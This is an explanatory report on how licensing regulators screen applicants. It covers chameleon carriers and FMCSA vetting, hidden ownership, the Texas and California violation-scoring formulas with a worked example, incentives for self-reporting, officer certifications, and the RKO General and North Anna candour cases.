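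From 2005 to 2010, GAO flagged 5,640 of about 326,000 new applicants, or 1.7 per cent. The yearly number rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. By the end of 2010, 18 per cent of the flagged carriers had been in a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. The FMCSA was three times as likely to have fined the flagged carriers, but it had ordered only 7 per cent of them off the road, compared with 11 per cent of the rest.

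This is good evidence that the flag has some value, but it doesn't establish that the flagged firms were chameleons. GAO did not investigate those firms, but it did test the idea indirectly. Older firms with a motive matched new applicants about twice as often as those without one, which would not be expected if the matches were all coincidence or ordinary business. Innocent explanations remain possible, since an owner whose company went bankrupt may have a good reason to start another.

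The threefold difference in crash rates probably overstates how much worse the flagged firms were per mile. The rates are raw percentages that don't adjust for how many trucks each firm ran or how far, and GAO included firms that never operated. The motive test tends to select predecessors that were busy enough to crash or attract a fine, and their successors may also have been busier than the typical newcomer. GAO's method would have flagged only about 5 per cent of the roughly 19,800 new carriers that later had a severe crash.

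The FMCSA objected that the method would miss a firm that changed its name before anyone recorded a violation. It then tried the method on chameleons it already knew about. Its report, *The Implementation of a Risk-Based Vetting Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* (2014), found that GAO's cut-off caught only some of them. A lower cut-off caught them all but also flagged a huge number of other applications that staff would have to check by hand. High-risk cases took about ten times as long to vet as low-risk ones. GAO's estimate that two or three extra specialists could handle the flagged freight carriers now looks optimistic, because it assumed these carriers would take no longer to vet than the average applicant.

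According to GAO, the agency went ahead anyway and extended vetting to all new applicants in February 2016. Yet in May 2026 its parent department, the Department of Transportation, still described registration as "rife with fraud" and estimated that several thousand suspicious numbers belonged to fraudulent carriers. The old system had asked new registrants for little more than an email address, a name and a physical address, according to the department's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026). Ten years of vetting had plainly not solved the problem, though the department had reason to criticize the old system because it was launching a replacement. FreightWaves' *FMCSA Delivers on 30-Year Promise With Motus Registration System* puts the number of new registrations at about 55,000 in the first half of 2025.

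The replacement, Motus, opened to supporting companies such as insurers in December 2025 and to carriers on 19 May 2026. Applicants must show a government identity document and have their faces scanned, and outside companies check that the business is a genuine legal entity. People who registered under the old system must also verify their identity before claiming their profiles, as Dills (2026) reports in *FMCSA's Motus*. That should clear out some dead entries. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Unveils Motus to Modernize Carrier Registration* quotes an official saying that 18 per cent of 2.2 million letters to registrants had come back undeliverable, because of fraud, closed businesses or other causes. It is too early to say whether Motus will catch many chameleons.

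### Checking the answers

An identity check confirms that a person is who she says she is. It will stop someone from registering under a stolen or invented name, which is a problem in trucking, but it won't reveal that the applicant's banned cousin paid for the trucks. Fingerprints link a person to a criminal record whatever name he gives, but they don't help if the applicant sends someone with a clean record.

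To find a relative's involvement, a regulator has to compare records that different offices hold. Vetting staff at the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) check state incorporation papers, consumer complaints and company websites, and ask local officials about the carrier. The agency also pays states to check a truck's identification number before registering it, so that a carrier ordered off the road cannot return by putting new plates on its vehicles. These records still produce false leads. The Government Accountability Office considered matching carriers by vehicle number but left this out of its formula, and the FMCSA warned that legitimate firms often buy second-hand trucks.

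A registry of beneficial owners would make much of this easier, because the regulator could compare the applicant's answer with what the company had already told another part of government. The United States nearly had one under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned 25 per cent or more of them or exercised substantial control. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. The exemption spares millions of small businesses a filing that few would have had reason to falsify, but it leaves a licensing agency to ask applicants directly and find its own ways to check their answers.

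Even the original registry would have missed some owners. The network vice-president and his family who secretly held shares in WOKO, the Albany radio station, had 24 per cent, just under the Treasury's threshold. Licensing agencies therefore need to ask their own questions, with lower thresholds. They can ask for share registers, loan agreements and bank records, and refuse the application if the documents don't come. They have the most power to do this before they issue a licence. The FMCSA can withhold operating authority until a suspected chameleon carrier explains itself, but once the carrier is operating, the agency has to prove the connection to the earlier carrier, and a 2010 ruling left it unsure whether state or federal law set the test.

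### Getting round the form

The simplest way to hide an owner is to use a nominee. The man who once lost a waste permit could give his sister-in-law the money to buy 30 per cent of Tarn Valley. The share register would show her name, she would pass the face scan, and her fingerprint check would find no criminal record. His involvement usually shows in the financing. She can't say where the purchase price came from, or he has personally guaranteed the company's bank loan, which people rarely do for a business in which they have no interest. The Office of Surface Mining lists similar signs for coal. Someone may control a mine if he guarantees the bond that covers restoring the land and expects to share in the profit or loss, or if he supplies the digging equipment in return for the coal. So the form should include questions about who financed each large stake and who guarantees the company's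 debts.

A special-purpose vehicle is a company that exists to hold one investment. Eight of them could each buy 4.9 per cent of Tarn Valley, 39.2 per cent in all, and a form with a 5 per cent disclosure threshold would list none of them. If one manager runs all eight, the regulator can add the stakes together, provided its rules allow it. Record-matching can find signs of this arrangement, such as a shared signatory or eight companies formed in the same week. A shared address is weaker evidence, because hundreds of unrelated companies may use the address of one law firm. GAO gave addresses half a point for much the same reason.

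The share register does not show voting agreements. Five investors with 4 per cent each can promise to vote together and act as a single owner of 20 per cent. A regulator might notice that they always vote alike, or that one of them has a board seat despite holding only 4 per cent, but usually it has to ask. The form should require copies of every agreement about votes or board appointments. In 2007 the Office of Surface Mining cut the words "alone or in concert with others" from its definition of control, calling them unnecessary, over the objection that regulators might then miss such groups. It said the remaining test still covered them. Keeping the words would have done no harm and given applicants clearer notice.

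A company can also pass screening with one set of managers and replace them once it has the licence. When the coal company Peabody Western replaced all of its officers and directors, the Office of Surface Mining treated this as a transfer of its permit that needed approval. An administrative judge disagreed, because after the 1999 ruling the agency could no longer presume that officers and directors controlled the company. The office accepted this, and under its 2007 definition a transfer happens only when the permit holder itself changes. A regulator that cares who runs the plant should make notice of such changes a condition of the licence, and should require its approval before anyone new takes one of the most senior posts.

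## Recording and scoring past violations

Once a regulator knows who is behind an application, it has to assess their record. Texas and California do this with published formulas, so anyone can check what counts and how much. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) rates sites that fall under the state's main pollution laws. Its method is set out in *Chapter 60*, a rule it revised after public comment in 2025, with the changes due to take effect by September 2026. California's Department of Toxic Substances Control (DTSC) scores only the plants that treat, store, transfer or dispose of hazardous waste under its permits. DTSC's *Violations Scoring Procedure* (2019) explains the system, which covered 78 plants at the time.

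### Which events count

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) gives most weight to final enforcement orders, court judgments and criminal convictions. It also counts notices of violation, which its staff send to companies when they find a breach, but under state law these stop counting after a year. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, wanted them to count for five years, pointing out that in fiscal year 2024 the agency issued 15,235 notices but only 1,083 administrative orders and 19 civil enforcement actions. The Associated General Contractors of Texas, a builders' trade body, supported leaving notices out of the calculation that identifies repeat violators, because a notice is not a final decision and often leads to a quick fix.

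A notice is only an accusation, so it should count for less than an order. TCEQ already does this, giving a major violation 10 points in a notice and 80 to 160 in an order or judgment. Its rule that notices stop counting after one year is harder to defend, because a company that received a dozen notices two years before its renewal gets the same score as an otherwise identical company that received none.

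Texas also ignores violations that local governments find, unless the local government wins a court judgment. Commenters on the new rule described a concrete plant that kept its satisfactory rating despite nearly twenty local notices, and TCEQ renewed its permit for ten years while a lawsuit was pending. The agency replied that local governments differ in how much they can inspect, so counting their findings would make ratings inconsistent across the state. That is a fair concern, but ratings are already inconsistent under the present rule, because they depend on which government sent the inspector.

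DTSC counts violations cited by its own inspectors, whether or not a fine follows. It stops counting a violation if the citation is withdrawn or the company successfully challenges it, as the law firm BakerHostetler explained in *California Subjects Hazardous Waste Facilities To New "Scoring" System That Raises Stakes* (2018).

Texas assigns a company 160 points for a major violation if it fights the case in court and loses, 100 if it agrees to an enforcement order, and 80 if the agreed order includes a denial of liability. Some reduction for settling is sensible, but a denial of liability has no bearing on what happened at the site, so it is odd that including one lowers the score by 20 points.

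Neither state scores near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) unless they broke a rule. Some near misses do break a rule in Texas, where running equipment in a way that could cause an unauthorised release is itself a moderate violation. A regulator would learn of most others only from the company, which would soon stop reporting them if they counted against it.

### How long a violation counts

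In Texas an order stays on the record for five years and counts in full for the first two. If the company has done everything the order required, the points then fall to 75 per cent, to 50 per cent after three years and to 25 per cent after four. California gives violations from the past ten years equal weight. DTSC's *Violations Scoring Procedure Revisions Listening Session* (2021) raised the options of a look-back period of three or five years, or heavier weights for recent scores. The 2022 scores still covered 2012 to 2021, according to DTSC's *Violations Scoring Procedure* (2023).

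If the aim is prediction, older violations should count for less, because managers leave and companies replace their equipment. But a plant inspected every other year would have only two or three inspections in a five-year period, too few to reveal much. A ten-year period with a Texas-style discount for age would probably work better than either state's rule.

The start of the look-back period also matters. Texas counts five years from the final order, and industry groups complained that a plant with illegal emissions from 2018 to 2020 and an order in 2025 would carry the points until 2030, even if it had complied with the rules since 2020. TCEQ answered that the look-back period was outside the scope of its revision, and that its executive director could raise the rating of a site in that position. If the period ran from the violation instead, a company could avoid the points by prolonging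 its case for five years. A regulator could count from the violation and extend the period by any delay the company caused.

### Severity, repetition and repair

Under its *Hazardous Waste Permit Decision Criteria* (2018), DTSC rates each violation as major, moderate or minimal on two measures: the harm it could have caused and how far the company departed from the rule. A grid converts the two ratings into a score. A major rating on both gives 25 points, and a minimal rating on both gives 2.

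Only "Class I" violations go on the grid. A violation is Class I if it poses a significant threat to health, safety or the environment, or if it could defeat certain aims of the statute, such as preventing leaks or making sure that a company can pay to close its plant. The California Court of Appeal confirmed this in *Safety-Kleen of Cal., Inc. v. Dept. of Toxic Substances Control* (2024), rejecting the company's argument that a Class I violation must pose a significant threat. Safety-Kleen's oil and hazardous-waste plant in Newark, California, had a score of 17.36 in 2019, which was acceptable but close to the cut-off of 20.

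The court also let DTSC count as Class I eight old violations that the agency had first put in the milder Class II. It reasoned that the agency could correct the label on any violation that met the Class I definition. This seems right as a reading of the rule, but it is hard on the company, which had less reason to contest the violations when they were Class II and, years later, may no longer have the evidence to do so.

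Texas uses lists instead of a grid. Major violations include falsifying records, defying an order and releasing enough pollution to cause harm. Moderate violations include keeping none of the required records, and minor ones include keeping most but not all of them.

California and Texas both add points for repeated violations. In California, a second violation of the same kind scores 25 per cent more points, a third 50 per cent more and any later one 100 per cent more, if it falls within three years or three inspections of the earlier ones, whichever is longer. Oregon's schedule of fines, *OAR 690-260-0070*, is harsher. It multiplies the base fine by two for a second similar violation, three for a third and four for a fourth. Texas keeps a separate tally, which gives each repeated violation 2 points if it is minor, 10 if moderate and 50 if major. A simple site with 150 of these points is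 a "repeat violator", and TCEQ adds 500 points to its main score.

It is not always clear what counts as the same violation. Industry groups in Texas wanted the term to cover only failures of the same equipment with the same root cause. TCEQ looks instead at whether the violations broke the same subsection of its rules, because it often can't tell what caused a failure and thinks finding out is the company's job. For screening, TCEQ's broader test is usually better, because a company whose valve, pump and pipe all leak probably has a maintenance problem. But the industry groups noted that one Texas rule covers permit violations of every sort, so two breaches may have nothing in common.

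Companies get less credit for fixing violations. Texas reduces the points only after a company has complied with the order, and California's score has no term for correction, so a plant has to wait for better inspections to improve its score. California's score also leaves out intent. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 22 § 66272.63* (1997) raises a fine by 50 to 100 per cent if the company broke the rule intentionally, but *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 22 § 66271.50* bars DTSC from considering fines when it works out the score. A deliberate leak and a careless one can therefore earn the same points. This is a serious gap for a regulator assessing character, which the South Texas board judged partly by knowledge and intent.

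A buyer can inherit a site's record of violations. Safety-Kleen acquired the Newark plant in 2013, but DTSC scored inspections there going back to 2009. In 2021 the agency considered scoring only the new owner's years. Texas keeps the previous owner's violations at the site but separates them from the new owner's, and leaves out what the previous owner did elsewhere. If the buyer's other sites all have good ratings and it signs an agreement to clean up a bad one, TCEQ must treat the site as satisfactory until the next rating. The Texas approach seems a good compromise, because it lets competent firms take over bad sites without erasing the record at every sale.

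### One applicant under both formulas

California's facility score is an average:

total of the inspection scores over ten years ÷ number of inspections

A score below 20 is "acceptable", 20 to just under 40 is "conditionally acceptable", and 40 or more is "unacceptable". Either of the two worse ratings can lead to audits or the loss of the permit.

The Texas site rating is a single fraction, as an earlier version of the rule wrote it out in *Adopted Formula for Site Ratings*. Slightly simplified, it is:

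(violation points + repeat-violator points − self-audit points) ÷ (complexity points + 0.1 × clean investigations)

Violation points include 500 for each felony count and 250 for each misdemeanour. Complexity points rise with a site's size and the number of permits it holds. TCEQ rounds the clean-investigation term up to a whole number, and can cut the result by up to 25 per cent for a certified environmental management system and voluntary pollution programmes. Ratings below 0.10 fall in the best class. A site with fewer than 15 complexity points is "unsatisfactory" if its rating is above 60; otherwise the threshold is 55.

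Kestle Solvents, an invented company with forty employees, stores solvent waste at one site and applies to renew its permit. In Texas it would have 9 complexity points: 4 for its storage permit, 1 for its waste registration, 1 for having a few storage units and 3 for being a small business. Inspectors have visited five times in ten years. After the visit three years ago, Kestle agreed to an order without denying liability. The order took effect six months later, and Kestle has since complied with it. The latest visit led only to a notice. The table assumes that California would put every violation in Class I.

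| Inspection | What inspectors found | Texas points | California points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years ago | Flammable drums beside a heater | Too old | 25 |
| | Waste outside the permitted area | Too old | 20 |
| 6 years ago | Nothing | Too old | 0 |
| 4 years ago | Nothing | Adds 1 to divisor | 0 |
| 3 years ago | Drums leaking into soil | 100 × 0.75 = 75 | 25 |
| | No groundwater testing | 60 × 0.75 = 45 | 20 |
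| | No inspection logs | 60 × 0.75 = 45 | 6 |
| 9 months ago | No inspection logs again | 4 | 6 × 1.25 = 7.5 |
| **Total** | | 169 | 103.5 |
| **Divisor** | | 9 + 1 = 10 | 5 |
| **Score** | | 16.9 | 20.7 |

Kestle is satisfactory in Texas, where its score could more than triple before it failed. In California it is only conditionally acceptable and would have to hire an auditor. The main reason for the difference is the look-back period. Violations from eight years ago account for 45 of Kestle's 103.5 points in California and none of its points in Texas.

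Small changes to the record can have strange effects under each formula. Suppose DTSC inspects Kestle once more and finds a new violation worth 6 points. The total rises to 109.5, but the divisor rises to 6, so the score falls to 18.25 and Kestle becomes acceptable. An average improves whenever the latest result is better than the previous average, even if that result is a violation. Texas avoids this by putting only clean investigations in the divisor, but because of the rounding, one clean investigation counts as much as ten.

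In Texas, by contrast, one more violation can raise a rating sharply. If the order had listed two leaks, Kestle's rating would have been 24.4. With three, it would have had 150 repeat-violation points, TCEQ would have added 500 to its main score, and its rating would have been 81.9, which is unsatisfactory. The second leak would have added 7.5 points to the rating, and the third 57.5. In California, each extra leak found on that visit would have added 5.

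In Texas, how a case ends can affect a company's rating as much as what happened. If Kestle's agreed order had included a denial of liability, its rating would have been about 13. If Kestle had contested everything in court and lost, its rating would have been nearly 30 for the same leak and missing paperwork.

### Counts and exposure

A regulator that ranked firms by raw violation counts would mostly be ranking them by size. Suppose firm A has 40 sites and 20 violations found in 400 inspections, while firm B has 2 sites and 2 violations found in 4 inspections. A has ten times as many violations, but B has twice as many per site (1 against 0.5) and ten times as many per inspection (0.5 against 0.05).

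Whether to compare violations per site or per inspection depends on how long violations last. A cracked floor stays cracked until someone repairs it, so one inspection will find it about as well as ten would, and violations per site is the fairer comparison. If staff sometimes leave a gate unlocked, inspectors will catch it more often when they visit more often, so violations per inspection makes more sense. Most records include both kinds, which is a reason to calculate both figures. The reason for the inspections also matters. If inspectors visit A on a schedule and B only when they suspect something, B's rate per inspection will exaggerate how badly it usually behaves.

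B has also had very few inspections. If its true rate were the same as A's, one violation in every twenty inspections, the chance of finding two or more violations in four inspections would be about 1.4 per cent, assuming that inspections are independent and each finds at most one violation. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation if the regulator looked only at B. But if the regulator searched 200 small firms that were all as good as A, each inspected four times, it should expect to find about three with records this bad.

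California divides a plant's total violation score by its number of inspections because some plants are inspected much more often than others, though in 2021 it considered using the total instead. Texas divides mainly by a site's complexity, reasoning that more can go wrong at a refinery than at a petrol station. Better Brazoria, a local environmental group, objected that Texas was forgiving violations at the most dangerous plants.

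The arithmetic supports the group. A site with 60 complexity points and up to ten clean investigations would need 29 major violations in recent agreed orders to be rated unsatisfactory, even after TCEQ added the 500 points for a repeat violator. Kestle would need three such violations. Complexity points mostly measure permits and equipment, and nothing in the rule establishes that violations rise in proportion to them, although a refinery does have more that can go wrong than a small solvent store.

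Operators of small sites have the opposite complaint. The Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews Texas agencies for the legislature, found that the formula penalized simple sites disproportionately. TCEQ responded by raising the cut-off for simple sites from 55 to 60. A site with 2 complexity points, no clean investigations and two moderate violations in a new agreed order has a rating of 120 ÷ 2 = 60, so it would have failed under the old cut-off and just passes under the new one. The change helps a few borderline sites but keeps the method that caused the problem.

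A company with several sites gets a rating for each site and another for the whole company, according to TCEQ's *Compliance History Basics*. The company rating is an average of the site ratings, weighted by complexity. If one site is rated 5 with 90 complexity points and another is rated 80 with 10, the company's rating is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 80 = 12.5. The large site's good rating hides the small site's bad one, so a regulator needs to look at both the site and company ratings.

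An empty record is also different from a clean one. Commenters in Texas said that about 90 per cent of the entries in TCEQ's database were "unclassified", meaning the agency had no information to rate. TCEQ said that many of these were building sites, offices and other places that it rarely has reason to examine. Existing records may also be wrong. *RCRA Compliance Data* (2019), a set of slides from the California CUPA Training Conference for hazardous-waste inspectors, cites a federal website that listed 193 California facilities as out of compliance for three years or more. The speakers asked how many of those had unresolved violations and how many just had data errors. Applicants should be able to see and correct their records before the regulator scores them, as Texas allows.

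### Self-reported violations

A company's record of violations depends on how often it breaks the rules and how often someone notices. In Texas, large plants hold air and wastewater permits that require them to report their own violations. At simpler sites, the state mostly relies on its investigators to find violations. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) cites violations found either way, so a plant that monitors itself carefully can look worse than a poorly monitored one.

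TCEQ tried to correct for this after refineries and chemical companies objected to its draft rule, which would have made a site a repeat violator at 100 repeat-violation points, or 150 if it was complex. The final rule has five thresholds, from 150 to 550. The correction is imprecise because a complex plant gets a higher threshold whether it reports everything or almost nothing, and the threshold also applies to violations that inspectors found themselves. Giving self-reported violations a lower weight would be more precise.

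The agency should not ignore small releases, though. Better Brazoria noted that the TPC chemical plant at Port Neches, Texas, had more than eighty emissions events in the five years before it exploded. One plant is weak evidence, because people look up a plant's history after an explosion, and other plants may have had as many events without exploding. But if frequent small releases point to poor maintenance, a regulator that ignored them would lose one of its few early signs of trouble.

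Counting self-reported violations against companies gives them a reason not to report. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of S points if an inspector finds it, the chance of that is q, and the regulator reduces the penalty by a fraction d if the company reports it first. The penalty for reporting is (1 − d)S and the expected penalty for silence is qS, so reporting leads to a lower penalty only if d is greater than 1 − q. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the discount must exceed 95 per cent.

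Under title 22, section 70957 of the California Code of Regulations, a hospital gets 20 per cent off a fine if it found and fixed the problem before the state found it. By the same reasoning, this would encourage a hospital to report a problem only if the state had more than an 80 per cent chance of finding out anyway. The calculation leaves out legal duties to report and employees who might tell the regulator, so real companies have more reason to be honest than it implies. Still, a small discount is unlikely to persuade many companies to report.

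A regulator can also discourage concealment by counting a hidden violation k times as much when it comes to light. Reporting then carries a lower expected penalty than hiding if 1 − d is less than kq, where d is the discount for reporting and q is the chance of detection. With a discount of half and a 5 per cent chance of detection, k has to be more than 10. This is one practical reason to treat a lack of candour as much worse than the violation it hides.

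In Texas, a company can get immunity from administrative and civil penalties by notifying TCEQ that it plans to audit itself and then disclosing the violations it finds. The formula then takes off 10 points for each major violation disclosed, 4 for each moderate one and 1 for each minor one. At Kestle, disclosing a moderate violation this way would improve the rating by 0.4, while an agreed order for the same violation would worsen it by 6, so almost all the incentive comes from avoiding the order.

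It is harder to tell whether such offers make companies report more violations. TCEQ used several years of data to simulate how its repeat-violator thresholds would affect different sites, but its explanation of the rule gives no figures on how immunity has affected disclosure. Counting reports would not settle the question, because the number rises both when companies become more honest and when they break more rules. A more useful measure is how often companies had already reported the violations that inspectors find. If that rate rose after a regulator introduced immunity, companies would probably be hiding less. Without such figures, immunity is a reasonable bet for minor violations that a company has fixed, but a worse one for serious or repeated violations, because a company could break the rules, confess and do it again.

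### Scores and judgement

The main argument for a formula is that it is consistent and transparent, which is how DTSC describes its procedure. A company can check the arithmetic, compare itself with its competitors and predict how the next inspection will affect its permit. An official also has less room to favour a friend. The results are also easy to sort. In 2019 the agency found 64 plants acceptable, 9 conditionally acceptable and 5 unacceptable, and the figures for 2020 were 64, 11 and 3.

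But people make many of the important judgements before anyone calculates a score. The *Violation Classification Guidance Sheet* (2020), for inspectors in California, lists intent, patterns of neglect and the facility's regulatory history among the factors for deciding how serious a violation is. A bad history could therefore raise a new violation's score twice, first by putting it in a higher class and then by making it count as a repeat. When Safety-Kleen disputed its scores, an official reduced two violations to zero and lowered some of the others, leaving the plant with a score of 14.86. If a score can change that much on review, a difference of a point or two between applicants means very little.

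A published cut-off also gives companies more reason to contest violations. BakerHostetler warned readers that one bad inspection could affect a plant's score for the next decade, and advised them to consider contesting both the violations and their scores. Some of these disputes will correct mistakes, but others will take up inspectors' time over violations that a company would once have fixed without arguing.

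Regulators who judge case by case can consider factors that the formulas leave out. The South Texas board could ask why the company had broken the rules and what its managers did afterwards. Texas gives falsifying a record the same points as a harmful leak, but a board that cared about candour might well refuse a licence over the falsified record and forgive the leak. Such inquiries are slow, though, and no agency could hold one for every site in Texas.

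Reviewers should use the score to decide which files to read closely. These should include the files of every applicant near or above a cut-off, and of any applicant that has falsified records, whatever its score. Kestle's file would be among them, since one more inspection could move it into a different class.

Texas already lets TCEQ's executive director override the formula by exempting a site from repeat-violator status if the nature of the violations doesn't justify it. Better Brazoria objected that the rule has no clear criteria for this, and TCEQ said it needed the discretion for events beyond a company's control. Both have a point, and the agency could address the objection by publishing a short reason for each exemption. Anyone can already request the papers from an appeal, but published reasons would make it much easier to notice if large companies were getting most of the exemptions.

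## Taking sworn statements from officers

A score can only count violations that somebody has found or reported. To learn about others, the regulator depends on the firm's filings. Dozens of people may have worked on a filing without any of them knowing it was false, so an officer certification makes one senior person responsible for its accuracy.

### Four things to swear to

Suppose the regulator requires the head of operations at Tarn Valley Isotopes, the fictional processor of radioactive material, to sign a sworn statement before it will renew the licence. She could swear that the application is true, which covers facts that anyone can later check against the records, such as the owners' names and the number of leaks last year.

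An officer could also swear that she made a reasonable inquiry before signing. This statement is about her own conduct, so it can be false even if every figure in the application is correct. It is meant to force the company to check itself. She has to ask who counted the leaks and how, and the people who counted them know she will ask.

It is hard for an officer to swear that the company currently complies with its licence, because the statement covers conditions that nobody may have checked for months. An honest officer at a large plant can rarely be sure that every condition is met, so a sensible form lets her list exceptions. These exceptions are often the most useful part of the statement, because inspectors can use them to find the problems.

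Finally, she could swear that the company will comply in future. She can't know this, so a later breach wouldn't prove that she lied. She would be lying only if she already meant to break the rules or knew that the company couldn't follow them, perhaps because it had just sacked the only technician who tests the alarms. The promise is mainly useful for establishing who is accountable if things go wrong.

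Certification also lets a regulator punish a lie when the underlying harm is hard to define. An offence of running a plant carelessly is difficult to write and harder to prove, but an officer's sworn statement that staff tested all twelve alarms in March is either true or false. This is part of the appeal of proposals to make AI executives certify safety measures under penalty of perjury. The advantage disappears if the statement is vague, since no prosecutor could disprove an oath that the company takes safety seriously.

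### Four legal models

American reactor companies apply for their licences under oath or affirmation. Under section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in the application, even if nobody prosecutes the person who signed it.

Air pollution permits for large American plants use all four statements. A "responsible official", usually a senior executive or the manager of a big plant, certifies that the application is true, accurate and complete, based on a belief "formed after reasonable inquiry". The application also certifies whether the plant now complies and states that the plant will keep meeting the requirements it already meets. The official certifies compliance again at least once a year.

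Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. Section 906 requires a separate certificate. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the law's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the officer does so wilfully.

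The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which covers banks and other financial firms, holds managers accountable without an oath. Regulators approve senior managers before they start, and the firm files a statement of what each one is responsible for. If the firm then breaks a rule in a manager's part of the business, regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. They don't need to show that the manager said anything false, though they do have to argue about what was reasonable. The statement of responsibilities also makes it harder for a firm to decide after a scandal who was responsible.

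### RKO General

RKO General, a subsidiary of the tyre maker General Tire, owned television and radio stations. The D.C. Circuit's *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981) traces the companies' dispute with the FCC to 1965, when RKO applied to renew its television licence in Los Angeles. A rival applicant objected that General Tire bought goods from suppliers on the understanding that they would advertise on RKO's stations. Rivals also challenged RKO in Boston and New York, and the FCC made the Los Angeles and New York renewals depend on the outcome in Boston.

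An administrative law judge decided the Boston case in RKO's favor in June 1974. Before the FCC ruled on the appeals, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began looking into questionable payments by General Tire. In December 1975 one of RKO's Boston rivals asked the FCC to reopen the case, alleging bribery and secret accounts. RKO answered in January 1976 that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation".

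In February the SEC opened a formal investigation, and General Tire told its own shareholders about the SEC's preliminary findings. RKO didn't tell the FCC about them until 14 May, four days after General Tire's settlement with the SEC. Under the settlement, General Tire had to investigate itself. In its report, released in July 1977, the company admitted bribery and fraud abroad, secret cash for political contributions at home, and gaps in RKO's financial records.

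In June 1980 the FCC refused to renew any of the three licences. It relied on the advertising deals, false financial reports and RKO's lack of candour, and gave some weight to General Tire's other misconduct. The appeals court upheld only the finding on candour as a ground for refusal. It thought it unfair to disqualify a company in 1980 for deals from the early 1960s that were not clearly improper at the time.

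RKO had certified that its financial reports were complete and accurate, but its accounts of barter deals were not. The FCC inferred that RKO's controller must have known this because he had repeatedly tried to improve the bookkeeping. RKO swore that it had not wilfully misled anyone, and the court rejected the FCC's finding because the FCC could not decide what the company knew without a hearing. The inference would also have set a bad precedent, since the FCC was using the controller's attempts to fix the problem as evidence against the company.

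The lack of candour was much easier to establish. FCC rules required applicants to report within thirty days any substantial change that might affect a decision, and the agency only had to compare RKO's filings with General Tire's later admissions. RKO argued that its January statement was technically correct, but the court replied that the issue was what RKO had left out. It didn't matter whether RKO was protecting its parent or the parent had withheld information from RKO, because the licensee was responsible for the information. RKO couldn't blame its lawyers either, since the judges did not believe the lawyers had run the strategy without the executives.

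The FCC had more success with an omission from ordinary legal papers than with a signed certificate, because it did not have to prove anyone's state of mind to prove the omission.

A company accused by a rival would normally deny everything and wait for proof, and RKO may have thought it was doing no more than that. The court said that a licence applicant, unlike a defendant, has a duty to volunteer facts. This seems right, since the FCC had to license thousands of stations on the strength of their own filings. But the court was wary of letting agencies skip hearings. It said that in future they could do so only if the misconduct happened in front of them and was beyond denial, and the company knew what was at issue and had a chance to speak. It upheld the refusal in Boston and sent the Los Angeles and New York cases back to the FCC. In April 1982 the Supreme Court declined to hear RKO's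 appeal (The Christian Science Monitor, *Court lets license removal stand at Boston TV outlet*, 1982).

### North Anna

In the North Anna case, the engineer for VEPCO, a Virginia utility, never passed on what he had heard about faulting at the site. Nobody claimed that the company meant to deceive. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the licensing board found 12 false statements made between 1968 and 1973 and fined VEPCO $60,000, as part of the most severe penalties in the board's 13-year history. By the time the case left the agency in 1976, the findings had been reduced to seven false statements and the fine to $32,500. VEPCO went to court because it thought it had done nothing punishable, and a local environmental group did so because it thought the penalty was too mild.

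The Fourth Circuit's *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) upheld the NRC's order. The parties agreed that VEPCO had believed its statements when it made them. The NRC had ruled that this was no defence, and that silence on an issue of major importance to licensing could count as a false statement. An omission was material if a reasonable member of the agency's staff should consider the information in doing his job. Environmental Law Reporter's *Virginia Electric & Power Company v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) describes all seven statements as essentially failures to tell the agency about the geological faulting.

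According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1976), studies of the weathered rock at the site proved beyond reasonable doubt that the fault was not "capable", the NRC's term for a fault that might still move. The NRC fined VEPCO for keeping the agency from judging that for itself.

There was an exception for opinions. The NRC cleared VEPCO on two charges about a consultant's view of the geology, because the consultant sincerely held that view and had investigated properly. The court indicated that an insincere opinion, or a false factual claim presented as an opinion, might be treated differently. Without this exception, experts would have had good reason to avoid stating a view.

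Unlike a rule against deliberate lies, the strict rule gives a company a reason to make sure that news from the site reaches whoever writes the application. But an applicant afraid of omitting something may overwhelm the regulator with documents. It also seems unfair to treat an honest mistake like a fraud. The NRC dealt with this through the size of the penalty, which the court upheld partly because VEPCO had not intended to deceive. The NRC later drafted a rule setting out when it may apply the term "material false statement". A licensing law could likewise set modest penalties for any material omission by the company and severe ones, including refusal of the license, for intentional omissions.

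### Does signing make people more honest?

Certification might also work by changing how people behave when they sign. This is hard to test using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, because the law applied to almost every company listed in the United States at about the same time. It also created a new regulator for auditors and new rules on internal controls, so any improvement in company accounts could have come from those changes instead of the signatures.

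A 2016 Dutch law required people with the country's professional accounting degree to take a one-time integrity oath, so it applied to some finance chiefs but not others. *Can Integrity Pledges Improve Financial Reporting?* (Jonas Heese, Gerardo Perez Cavazos and Caspar David Peter, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) compares how reporting changed at the two groups of companies over the next three years. Companies whose finance chief had to take the oath manipulated their earnings less, both through aggressive accounting and by cutting spending such as maintenance to reach a profit target. There was no such effect where the chief executive was the accountant, which makes sense because chief executives don't usually prepare the accounts.

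The oath added no new penalties, so the improvement is some evidence that a promise alone can matter, but the summary doesn't give its size. The law was also meant to improve the audit profession, and finance chiefs who were accountants may have felt more scrutiny in those years than other finance chiefs did, regardless of the oath.

Laboratory research on signing has a troubled history. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four co-authors reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. They ran two laboratory studies, with 101 and 60 people, and a field experiment in which 13,488 car-insurance customers reported their mileage. Governments spent time and money putting the idea into practice.

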